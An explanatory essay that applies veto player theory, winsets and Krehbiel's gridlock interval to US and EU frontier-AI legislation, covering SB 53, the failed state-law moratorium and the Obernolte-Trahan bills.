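# Veto players and institutional chokepoints in AI legislation

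## Veto players, chokepoints and the path of an AI bill

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some governments legislate easily and others hardly at all. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Axios, 2025). By the end of September, California had enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal ban needed the consent of both chambers of Congress and the president, while SB 53 needed the consent of both chambers of the state legislature and the governor. Each proposal faced three veto players, so their number alone does not explain why one failed and the other passed. The outcome also depends on who holds those positions, what they want, and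 how large a majority each chamber needs.

### Institutional and partisan players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as individual or collective actors whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The status quo is the law that stays in force if nobody agrees on anything new. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, conceded that "default outcome" would be more exact, since rules or a vote in parliament sometimes set a different fallback, but the two usually coincide. The status quo also includes enacted laws that have not yet taken effect. If an AI law starts long after its enactment and the legislature does nothing in the meantime, its duties still begin on schedule.

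Tsebelis does not count a body as a veto player if it can only delay legislation or embarrass people. Britain's House of Lords can delay a bill, but the House of Commons can eventually overrule it, so he treats Britain as if it had a single chamber.

Tsebelis divides veto players into two kinds. Institutional veto players get their power from a constitution; in the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. No constitution gives a junior partner the right to block a bill, but the partner can threaten to leave the government, and that threat is usually enough to stop it. A Danish liberal leader, whom Tsebelis quotes at second hand, said of his party's position in a coalition, "We could stop everything we did not like."

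A partisan veto is less binding than an institutional one. Coalition partners may all agree on a bill and still lose it when their own members defect in parliament. A large coalition may have the votes to pass a bill over a small partner's objection, if it is willing to risk that partner's resignation from the government. The number of partisan veto players also changes with elections and coalition deals, whereas the number of institutional ones changes only through constitutional amendment.

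American parties have mostly been too loose to fit this scheme, so *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) treats the country as having three institutional players, whose positions are closer in some years than in others. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a party with 41 seats can stop most bills if it holds together. Tsebelis concludes that significant legislation needs the minority party's agreement. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) accordingly observes that a federal law overriding state AI rules would require agreement with Senate Democrats, although Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency at the time.

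The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of the Senate, but passing a contested bill will still require votes from both parties. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027 they will need at least four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill, and then the signature of a Republican president.

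### Chokepoints and lobbies

A chokepoint is a stage in lawmaking at which somebody can stop a bill, and a veto player is whoever controls that stage. The distinction is useful because the stage outlasts its occupant. A committee with authority over AI bills remains a chokepoint after an election, though its new chair may want the opposite of what the old one wanted. Politicians also value these stages for their own sake. When House Democrats considered a special panel on AI for the new Congress, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own committees' territory, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

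Some chokepoints can be bypassed. A bill normally goes through a committee, but the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that a chamber can, less commonly, take up a bill that no committee has approved. A committee chair is therefore not a veto player on the strict definition. Tsebelis faced the same difficulty in classifying a chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee who had blocked initiatives of two successive presidents. He called such people de facto veto players and left them out of his comparison of countries because their power depends too much on the person and the policy area. He added that a case study must identify every relevant player. A study of AI legislation is a case study, so it should include committee chairs and courts.

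Scholars disagree about which actors count as veto players. Ganghof (2003) identifies the status of powerful actors such as courts as one of the basic problems of veto-player analysis. This is a serious problem because an analyst who can add veto players after a bill fails can explain any failure by finding someone who disliked the bill. Analysts can guard against this by asking beforehand whose refusal would be decisive under the rules of procedure, and how difficult it would be to bypass that person.

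Lobbies fail this test because a technology company cannot vote in a legislature or sign a bill, however much it spends. The best evidence that the distinction matters comes from health insurance. *Political Arenas* (Immergut 1990) compares attempts in France, Switzerland and Sweden to bring medicine under public insurance and control doctors' fees. Doctors with private patients opposed these plans in all three countries. In Sweden and Switzerland, well over 90 percent of doctors belonged to a single association. French doctors were split among rival organisations, and estimates of their union membership ranged from under 40 to over 60 percent. If organisation decided such contests, Swedish and Swiss doctors should have done about equally well, and French doctors worst.

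The Swedish doctors had the least success. Swiss opponents could use national referendums, in which voters rejected health insurance plans, and French opponents could lobby the weak parliament of the Fourth Republic. Sweden offered such an opening only once, briefly. Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". The parallel with AI is loose, because she chose narrow disputes about money so that the doctors' interests would be the same everywhere, while AI companies do not all want the same laws. But in AI legislation too, a lobby wins when someone with a veto has reason to act on its wishes.

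Tsebelis used the term more loosely, allowing that a powerful interest group might count as a veto player in its own field. The stricter usage is more helpful for AI bills because it separates the company that asks for a veto from the governor who issues it. It also excludes public officials who have no vote on a bill. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Democratic side, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban on state AI laws. They had no vote in the Senate, though they may well have swayed senators.

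### Who can stop a bill, step by step

The table shows the usual route of a bill in three systems and the people or bodies that can stop it at each stage. State procedures differ in detail.

| Stage | US Congress | A typical US state | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Nobody: any member may introduce a bill | Nobody: any legislator may introduce a bill | The Commission, which can decline to propose a law |
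| Committee | The chair, by ignoring the bill; then a majority of the committee | The chair or a majority of the committee | Nobody for good: the full Parliament can overrule its committee |
| First chamber | House majority leaders, who control the schedule; then a majority of the House | Chamber leaders; then a majority | A majority of the Parliament |
| Second chamber | 41 senators, by refusing to end debate; then a majority | Chamber leaders; then a majority | Enough governments in the Council to deny a qualified majority |
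| Agreement on one text | Either chamber | Either chamber | Parliament or Council, during or after their negotiations |
| Executive | The president, unless two thirds of each chamber override | The governor, unless the legislature overrides, usually by two thirds | Nobody |
| After enactment | Courts | State and federal courts | The EU's Court of Justice |

Congress usually stops bills quietly. According to the Congressional Research Service, committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. A chair can therefore block a bill without publicly opposing it. If the committee acts on a bill, it amends it in a meeting called a markup and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

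House leaders then have two main ways to bring the bill to a vote. The first limits debate to 40 minutes and forbids floor amendments, but the bill needs two thirds of those voting to pass. The second requires only a simple majority, on terms that the Rules Committee proposes. The majority party holds nine of that committee's thirteen seats, and the party's leaders generally direct its work. Supporters of a bill that the two parties dispute therefore need to persuade the House majority's leaders.

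The Senate gives its leaders much less control. Senators may debate even the motion to take up a bill, so supporters may need 60 votes to begin considering it and 60 again to bring it to a final vote. Leaders can move faster by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto, but overrides are rare enough that it usually accommodates the president's position in advance, which makes the president a veto player in practice.

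Except for Nebraska's, which has a single chamber, state legislatures work much like Congress, with a governor in the president's place. The main difference is that most states have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule, so an ordinary bill needs only simple majorities. Many legislatures also meet for only part of the year, so opponents can defeat a bill by delaying it until the session ends.

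For most European Union laws, including those on AI, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can make a formal proposal. The Parliament, elected by the voters of the member states, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then both adopt it, and no president can veto the result. The Council decides by qualified majority, which means 55 percent of the states (15 of the 27) with 65 percent of the EU's population. Thirteen governments can therefore block a law, and so can a group of four or more whose countries hold over 35 percent of the population. The Parliament and the Council normally settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that the Commission also attends, and each must then approve the agreed text. Tsebelis describes the EU as a system in which two or three actors must agree, because the Commission's consent is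 usually but not always required.

Partisan players act through the national governments. A small party in a national coalition can sometimes make its government abstain in the Council. Because the voting thresholds are calculated from all the member states and their whole population, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

Courts come last and, at least in the United States, act only when somebody sues. But they can still shape a bill before it passes. Tsebelis recounts that after the left won power in France in 1981, the majority grew so wary of the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, that it copied language from the Council's past rulings into its bills. He compares a requirement of court approval to an extra legislative chamber.

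### What counts as a frontier-AI measure

"Frontier" models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier-AI measure is a bill or law that imposes duties on the developers of these models, or that bars others from imposing such duties. Rules about how a hospital uses an AI system and bans on deepfakes fall outside this definition.

The most common type requires transparency. Developers must publish how they assess and manage severe risks, and often must report incidents to the government. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, withdrew a proposal of this type that would also have protected employees who disclose problems, but he plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

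Audits go further, because outsiders check what the developer has written. Both types appear in a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out its terms. The duties would fall on developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million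 per violation per day.

Liability rules apply after harm has occurred and determine when a developer must pay for it. The strongest type of AI rule gives a government the power to block a model. Lau and colleagues report that a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asks for both, along with mandatory incident reports. Blocking powers can also originate outside a legislature. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering an executive order that would require some frontier models to get government clearance before release, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

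The remaining type is preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal rule on the same matter. A statute that overrides state laws removes duties, but it changes the status quo as much as one that creates them. It therefore needs the same support from a House majority, normally 60 senators, and either the president or enough members of Congress to override a veto. If Congress does nothing, the state laws stand, so people who want fewer rules face the obstacles that usually work in their favor. Tsebelis argues more generally that whether people like a system that makes change hard depends on whether they like the status quo.

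The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. In the year to November 2026, its main attempts were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state laws.

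Preemption also appears in the same bills as new duties, which gives each side something to trade. The June draft would put a three-year freeze on state laws on how developers build AI.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Keith reports that Fiefia criticises the bill's three-year preemption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI", while Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state requirements could weigh especially heavily on small firms. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November 2026 rewrite would make the bill a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes at the end of that month, according to Lau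 and colleagues.

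## How veto players limit what can pass

The ban on state AI laws and California's SB 53 each needed the consent of three veto players, so explaining their different outcomes has to start with what those players wanted. Suppose every possible set of rules for frontier developers falls on a single scale from 0, where there are no binding rules, to 10, where a developer needs a government license before it can train a model. A duty to publish safety plans might sit near 2 and compulsory outside audits near 6. These positions, and those of the players in the examples that follow, are invented and don't describe any actual law or politician.

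Each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and of any two policies it prefers the one closer to that point. If nothing passes, the status quo q stays in place, so a player with ideal point x accepts a new policy p whenever |x − p| is smaller than |x − q|. On a line, those policies lie between q and 2x − q, the point equally far from x on the other side.

Suppose the status quo, q, is at 0, a light-touch player is at 1, and a strict player is at 6. The light-touch player accepts anything between 0 and 2, and the strict player accepts anything between 0 and 12, which covers the whole scale. Only policies between 0 and 2 suit them both. This range is the winset of the status quo, the set of policies that every required player prefers to it. A bill requiring audits, at 6, fails even though it is exactly what the strict player wants. The strict player can get at most a policy just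 under 2.

Adding a third player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged. A player at 0 already has its favorite policy, so it blocks every change. A player at 4 accepts anything between 0 and 8. That range includes everything the other two could agree on, so giving this player a veto makes no difference. In Tsebelis's term, the other two players absorb it.

### When state laws move the status quo

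Suppose Congress does nothing while several states pass laws that together amount to a 3. The status quo facing Congress moves from 0 to 3. The light-touch player wants weaker rules and accepts only policies between 0 and 3, while the strict player wants stricter rules and accepts only policies between 3 and 9. The two ranges meet only at the status quo, so the winset is empty and nothing passes.

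The states have also given the strict player more than a federal deal could have. When q was 0, the light-touch player would have refused anything above 2. The states' rules have since moved q to 3, and the light-touch player cannot undo them without the strict player's consent. Tsebelis makes the same argument about courts, which can interpret a statute as they like as long as the veto players cannot agree on a correction.

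Every status quo from 1 to 6 is stuck in this way, because any change would move policy further from one of the two players. The range of stuck positions therefore grows with the distance between the veto players. If the strict player stood at 4 instead of 6, only positions from 1 to 4 would be stuck, and the two players could agree to change a status quo of 5.

How much the distance between two players matters depends on where the law starts. With q at 0, the winset runs from 0 to 2 whether the strict player's ideal point is 4, 6 or 10, because the light-touch player sets the limit. With q at 10, the strict player sets the limit. It accepts nothing below 2 if its ideal point is 6, but any policy on the scale if its ideal point is 4.

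Analysts often do not know where the status quo is, because it depends on what the new law contains. Tsebelis gives the example of a law on workers' health and safety, which may touch medical care, factory standards, compensation and maternity leave, each with its own earlier statute. An AI bill that covers audits, incident reports and state preemption has the same problem. Tsebelis's solution is to average how much policy could change over all possible starting points. By that measure, policy is more stable when veto players are further apart.

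Veto player theory predicts policy stability better than it predicts change. Tsebelis argues that many veto players with widely differing policy preferences are enough to keep policy stable, while having few veto players only makes change possible. A government with a single veto player may leave the law alone because that player likes the law as it is.

### Counting the players

Tsebelis counts veto players in three steps:

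1. List the institutions whose consent the constitution requires.
2. Where a stable majority runs an institution, replace the institution with the party or parties that make up that majority.
3. Strike out every player whom the others absorb.

The first step runs into the problem that Ganghof raised about courts.

Some French government decrees need the president's signature, so the president can veto them. This veto changes nothing when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when the Socialist François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

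Absorption also works on a map with several dimensions. A line drawn at right angles through the midpoint between the status quo and a new policy separates the points closer to one from those closer to the other. If every existing player prefers the new policy, their ideal points all lie on its side of the line, and so does the whole area they enclose. An added player whose ideal point is within that area must therefore also prefer the new policy. On a single scale, the enclosed area is the stretch between the two most extreme players, so those two determine the winset and everyone between them can be ignored.

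According to Tsebelis, the United States has three veto players even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, because American parties do not vote as blocs. If they did, that party would be the only veto player.

### Who makes the proposal

The winset contains everything that could pass, but the players still have to choose one policy from it. A player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer is the agenda setter and picks the policy in the winset that it likes best. In the earlier example, the status quo is 0 and the players are at 1 and 6. If the light-touch player makes the offer, it proposes 1, its ideal, and the strict player accepts. If the strict player makes the offer, it proposes a policy just below 2. Either player therefore gets a policy nearly a full point closer to its ideal by being the one who proposes.

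The power to propose matters less as the winset, the set of policies that can defeat the status quo, shrinks. With the status quo at 3, no offer succeeds, so it makes no difference who proposes. Tsebelis found the contrast between proposing and vetoing in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes, shut out of government, "had only the right of protesting by their veto".

Tsebelis argues that in the United States this advantage belongs to Congress. A president may dominate the news and send over a draft, but Congress can rewrite it, and the president must then sign or veto the result. Bill Clinton's health care plan took two years to draft, and congressional committees then made so many contradictory changes that its supporters gave up. By the same reasoning, the Trump administration's policy framework for AI is a request, since Congress need not vote on it as written.

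Parliamentary governments have the stronger position because they introduce the bills and have enough procedural powers to keep the final law close to what they proposed. When two chambers disagree, a joint committee often writes the compromise, and each chamber votes on it without amending it. The committee then sets the agenda, so its membership and voting rule can shape a law as much as the chambers' preferences do.

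### Players with many members

Unlike a president, a legislative chamber has no ideal point of its own. This hardly matters under majority rule when policies differ on a single dimension, because a majority prefers a proposal to the status quo whenever the median member does. With two dimensions there is usually no such member, so one majority may prefer policy A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

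Tsebelis approximates a chamber as a single imaginary player near its center, with a margin of error. A median line has a majority of members on it or to one side, and a majority on it or to the other side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the yolk, and the imaginary player sits at its center. If the yolk has radius r and its center lies at distance d from the status quo, every policy that some majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of the center. A single person at the center would accept only policies within d of it. The additional 2r allows for the different majorities that the chamber could form.

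Cohesion is how close a player's members are to one another in their policy positions. When they are close, the yolk is small and majorities have little room to shift, so a more united chamber makes the status quo harder to change. The yolk also tends to shrink as the number of members with distinct positions grows, so treating the 435 members of the House as one player loses little accuracy.

If the House, the Senate and the president were three individuals and the status quo lay inside the triangle formed by their preferred policies, they could not agree on any change. But the House and Senate are large bodies, so small changes may still be possible. Tsebelis uses this to explain why Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while modest reforms later passed.

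If a chamber needs more than a simple majority, cohesion has the opposite effect and can make change easier. Suppose a chamber's five members sit at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 8, and the status quo, q, is at 0. Under simple majority rule, the middle member, at 4, decides, and anything up to 8 can pass. If four votes are necessary, the member at 1 decides, and nothing above 2 can pass. If the members instead sit closer together, at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the simple-majority result is the same because the middle member is still at 4. But the fourth vote now comes from the member at 3, so anything up to 6 can pass under the four-vote rule.

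When a vote requires a majority of all members, not just of those who take part, absences raise the share of those present who must agree. If a quarter of the members stay away, two thirds of those present must agree. If a third stay away, the share rises to three quarters, and if half do, everyone present must agree. Tsebelis reports that the European Parliament's leaders concentrated floor votes on Wednesdays for this reason.

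### Pivots and the gridlock interval

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel applied this kind of reasoning to Congress in his book *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He wanted to explain gridlock, the persistent failure to pass major laws even when a majority in Congress or the president seems to prefer them to the status quo. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the book, his central claim is that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. The legislator who casts it is called a pivot.

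Krehbiel's model has one legislature and one scale. Magazinnik sets out the order of moves in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The member in the middle proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The filibuster pivot then decides whether three fifths of the members will end debate. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and two thirds of the members can override a veto.

In this example, 100 senators line up from the one who wants the weakest AI rules to the one who wants the strictest. Sponsors of stricter rules need 60 votes to end debate, so they need the 41st senator. To override a veto, they need 67 votes, so they also need the 34th. Sponsors of weaker rules need 60 votes to end debate too, so they need the 60th senator. On a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, the president is at 1, the 34th senator at 2, the 41st at 3, the middle of the chamber at 5 and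 the 60th senator at 7.

Suppose the status quo is 2.5. Most senators want stricter rules, and the 41st senator will help to end debate on a bill at, say, 3. But the president vetoes it, and the 34th senator, who already finds the law too strict, refuses to override. Now suppose the status quo is 6. The middle of the chamber would like to loosen the rules and the president would sign the bill, but the 60th senator wants stricter rules and keeps the debate going. No status quo between 2 and 7 can change, a range Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval.

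Outside the interval, the more extreme the status quo is, the further a new law can move it. If the status quo is 0, the 34th senator accepts anything up to 4, so a bill just below 4 can become law over the president's veto. If it is 8, the 60th senator accepts nothing below 6, so the rules loosen by less than two points. If it is 10, the same senator accepts anything down to 4, so the middle of the chamber can get its ideal of 5. Magazinnik observes that policy changes tend to be large when they come, while a moderate status quo is hard to shift.

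In one worked case, the president vetoed a family leave bill. The status quo lay between the middle member and the veto pivot, with the president further out on the same side, so the majority wanted change but could not override the veto. In the other case, an economic stimulus package, the status quo lay beyond the filibuster pivot, which left room for a new law.

The model also explains why one party's control of the whole government does not end gridlock. Tsebelis cites the political scientist David Mayhew, who found no significant difference in the number of important American laws between periods of unified and divided government. Under either arrangement, the sixty-vote rule usually makes the minority party's consent necessary. In the new Congress, an AI bill that all 56 Democratic senators support would need four Republican senators to end debate and 11 to override a veto.

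### Trading strictness for uniformity

So far the players have disagreed about only one thing. AI bills raise at least one more question, which is how far a single national rule should replace state rules. A second scale measures this uniformity, from 0, where each state writes its own rules, to 10, where one federal rule displaces them all.

Each player now has two coordinates, with strictness first. The strict player is at (6,1) and wants demanding rules and plenty of freedom for the states. The light-touch player is at (1,6) and wants mild rules that apply across most of the country. The status quo is (0,0). Distance on this map is straight-line distance, so the strict player is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.08, from the status quo.

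| Policy | Distance from strict player (6,1) | Distance from light-touch player (1,6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (0,0) | √37 ≈ 6.08 | √37 ≈ 6.08 | Stays unless both prefer something else |
| Strictness alone (3,0) | √10 ≈ 3.16 | √40 ≈ 6.32 | Light-touch player refuses |
| Uniformity alone (0,4) | √45 ≈ 6.71 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | Strict player refuses |
| Package (3,4) | √18 ≈ 4.24 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | Both accept |

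Raising strictness alone goes further than the light-touch player wants and gives it nothing in return, and raising uniformity alone does the same to the strict player. The package combines both changes and passes because each player gains more on one scale than it loses on the other. Small changes could pass separately, since each player would like the other's scale to rise from 0 to 1 and would tolerate anything below 2, but larger changes have to come as a package.

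A package can also break the deadlock that state laws created. Suppose the status quo is (3,0), with strictness at 3 because of state rules and uniformity at 0 because there is no national standard. On strictness alone, these two players could not agree on any change. But both would prefer a bill at (4,2), which reduces the strict player's distance from 3.16 to 2.24 and the light-touch player's from 6.32 to 5. The light-touch player accepts stricter rules than it wants in exchange for a little more uniformity.

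Obernolte and Trahan's June draft makes this kind of trade, combining duties for developers with a freeze on state laws. Trahan's November rewrite of their later bill would score lower on uniformity, which may be one reason Obernolte had not signed on.

The right to propose matters far more on this map than it did on the line. If the status quo is again (0,0) and the strict player makes the only offer, it can propose about (5.3, 1.7), which is less than one point from its ideal and barely acceptable to the light-touch player. If the light-touch player makes the only offer, it can get about (1.7, 5.3). Both players prefer either package to the status quo, but the strict player's package is more than three times as strict as the other.

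A deal can be hard to change once it has passed. The package at (3,4) lies on the line between the two players' ideal points, so any move from there takes policy further from at least one of those points. If the package becomes law, the two players will not agree to amend it until their preferences change or a new player replaces one of them.

### Where the assumptions fail

This calculation gives strictness and uniformity equal weight for both players. Suppose instead that one point of uniformity matters as much to the strict player as two points of strictness, perhaps because it cares intensely about the states' freedom to act. Its distance from the status quo becomes √(6² + 2²), or 6.32, and its distance from the package at (3,4) becomes √(3² + 6²), or 6.71, so it now refuses the package. Neither ideal point has moved, so an analyst who knew the ideal points but not how much the players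 cared about each part would predict the wrong result.

Tsebelis also leaves out side payments, such as a promise that a player will get its way on another issue later. In the one-scale example with q at 0, a policy of 3 leaves the light-touch player one point worse off than no law would, so any favor worth more than one point would secure its consent. Tsebelis does not deny that such deals happen, but he objects that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable to everyone and leave nothing systematic to predict.

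Veto players can decide a vote. Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, follows a German tax reform through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. The center-left federal government needed 35 of the chamber's 69 votes and had 23, while the opposition had 28. The other 18 belonged to states whose coalition governments had agreed to abstain whenever the partners disagreed, and an abstention had the same effect as a no.

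The government wanted to cut the top income tax rate from 53 percent to 43 percent in stages. The opposition wanted to cut it sooner, to 42 percent or even 35 percent. Both sides preferred the government's bill to the status quo, so veto player theory implied that some version could pass. But the opposition announced that it would vote no, because it hoped to win the next state elections by making the government look incapable of reform.

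The government then turned to the states whose votes were uncertain. It offered Berlin money for its police, museums and Olympic stadium, Brandenburg money for roads, and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern money for roads and power plants. In July 2000 the bill passed by 41 votes to 28, with all 18 uncertain votes in favor. Merkel concludes that a winset is necessary but not sufficient for a law to pass, because parties want votes and offices as well as policies.

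American senators sometimes filibuster a bill to force a vote on something else. Senate Democrats did this repeatedly in the late 1990s to get votes on campaign finance reform, according to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*. A senator's opposition to an AI bill may therefore reveal little about the AI policy that senator would most prefer.

Krehbiel's model is simpler still. It places all policies on one scale, leaves out parties, interest groups and local spending that could be traded for votes, and assumes that members can freely amend bills on the floor. Magazinnik asks her students which of these assumptions might make the model fail. For AI bills, the single scale is an obvious one, because a deal on both how strict and how uniform the rules are can pass where a single scale would imply gridlock.

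The veto player model also leaves out time. Tsebelis notes that the House of Lords, which has no veto in his model, has killed British bills by delaying them until an election. When a bill's sponsors are in a hurry, even a player who can only delay it may win concessions.

### The test on European labor laws

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He identified the measures from NATLEX, the International Labour Organization's database, and from Roger Blanpain's encyclopedia of labor law. For most purposes, he treated the parties in government as the veto players. He expected fewer significant laws where those parties were more numerous and further apart, and more where governments lasted longer or differed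 more from their predecessors.

The evidence supported these hypotheses. Governments whose veto players stood further apart produced fewer significant labor laws, even after Tsebelis controlled for each government's duration and its distance from the previous one. He also reports that countries with many veto players passed more laws overall but fewer important ones. A raw count of AI bills enacted would therefore be a poor guide to a legislature's capacity for major change.

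Tsebelis's sample was small, with 75 significant laws, or about five per country, according to Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They also point out that when he split his data by type of government, distance reduced lawmaking in every type, but the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves.

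Later studies gave mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* examined unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000, and found that veto players limited ministers' ability to pursue their parties' goals. But Angelova and colleagues cite a study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 that found only a marginal effect. Another study, of whether 17 democracies ratified 52 international labor conventions, found no support for the theory.

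Angelova and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They coded more than 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, and checked them against over 200 from the OECD. This gave them about 5,600 reforms of social, labor, economic and tax policy in thirteen West European countries over roughly twenty years. They counted the reforms in each country and year, and allowed for lasting differences between countries. Governments passed more reforms when the economy was doing badly and when they stood further from their predecessors. Distance between the veto players had no reliable effect across all governments, but it reduced the number of reforms in minimal winning coalitions.

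Their explanation depends on whose consent a government needs. In a minimal winning coalition, the support of every governing party is both necessary and sufficient to pass a law. An oversized coalition can lose a party's support and still pass one. A minority government needs help from the opposition, so the governing parties are not the only ones who can stop a bill. The theory did best where the analyst's list of veto players matched the people whose votes were needed. Although the test covered only European countries, a study of Congress has an advantage in identifying veto players, because the Constitution and the Senate's rules specify most of the consents a bill requires.

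## Committees in the US Congress

The Constitution does not mention congressional committees. Each chamber creates them under its own rules, assigns them subjects and can overrule them, so a committee can stop a bill only as long as the chamber's majority allows it. Majorities usually allow it, and most bills get no further than the committee that first receives them.

### How a bill reaches a committee

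In the House, the Speaker refers each new bill to committees according to its subject, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on procedure. If a bill covers several subjects, the Speaker names a primary committee and also sends the bill to others, and each committee considers only the parts in its field. The Speaker can set a deadline for the additional committees, so they are less able to block a bill than the primary one.

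The agency that a bill puts in charge can affect which committee receives it. On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would let the federal government halt a dangerous AI model. The FRONTIER Act gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and it went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives it to the Department of Homeland Security and went to the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bills conflict because the FRONTIER Act would make an order from the Secretary of Commerce the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each committee could approve its own bill and leave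 House leaders to choose between them.

A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a markup. The bill then lapses when the two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Chairs also influence the text of bills that advance. In June 2026 the House Science Committee took up a bill on measuring how much energy and water data centers use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to add a provision on how that use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). She did not know whether the threat came from the chair, Brian Babin, or from his staff, but she withheld the amendment and the bill passed without it. If her account is right, the majority acted as an agenda setter by making her choose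 between its text and no bill.

### Ways around a committee

A discharge petition lets House members force a vote on a bill that a committee is holding. The petition needs 218 signatures, a majority of the full House, and members can file one only after the bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. Legislative days are days on which the House meets, so a long recess hardly advances the count. Few petitions succeed, because reaching 218 signatures requires some members of the majority party to defy their leaders.

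On September 16, 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If all 107 had signed a discharge petition for a particular bill, they would still have needed 111 more signatures.

Leaders have easier ways around a committee. In the House, majority party leaders can bring up a bill that no committee has approved except the Rules Committee, whose help they need. In the Senate, the majority leader can have a new bill placed directly on the list of measures awaiting floor action. Senators can often offer a stalled bill as an amendment to another bill.

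Sponsors can attach a stalled bill to one that has to pass. In November 2026, members of both parties tried to add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defense bill, using language from at least four bills. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. A committee chair has little chance of blocking a proposal that both leaders want in a must-pass bill.

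A committee is a weaker veto player than a chamber because its refusal can be overruled, while a chamber's is final. In practice, chairs have the most power over bills that matter a great deal to their sponsors but much less to the leadership.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that covered far more than frontier AI. Besides safety duties and limits on state laws, its table of contents lists sections on financial crime, free speech, school curricula, layoffs, cybersecurity and research. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena.

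A bill this broad also draws opponents from unrelated disputes. The draft would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a long-term extension had already stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Members who objected to that agency might then have held up the bill's rules for AI developers.

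The sponsors instead split the draft into separate bills. Saxena reports that there were eleven and that all eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July. But *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, published by the committee's Democrats, lists ten approved bills, and *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) dates the meeting to June 25.

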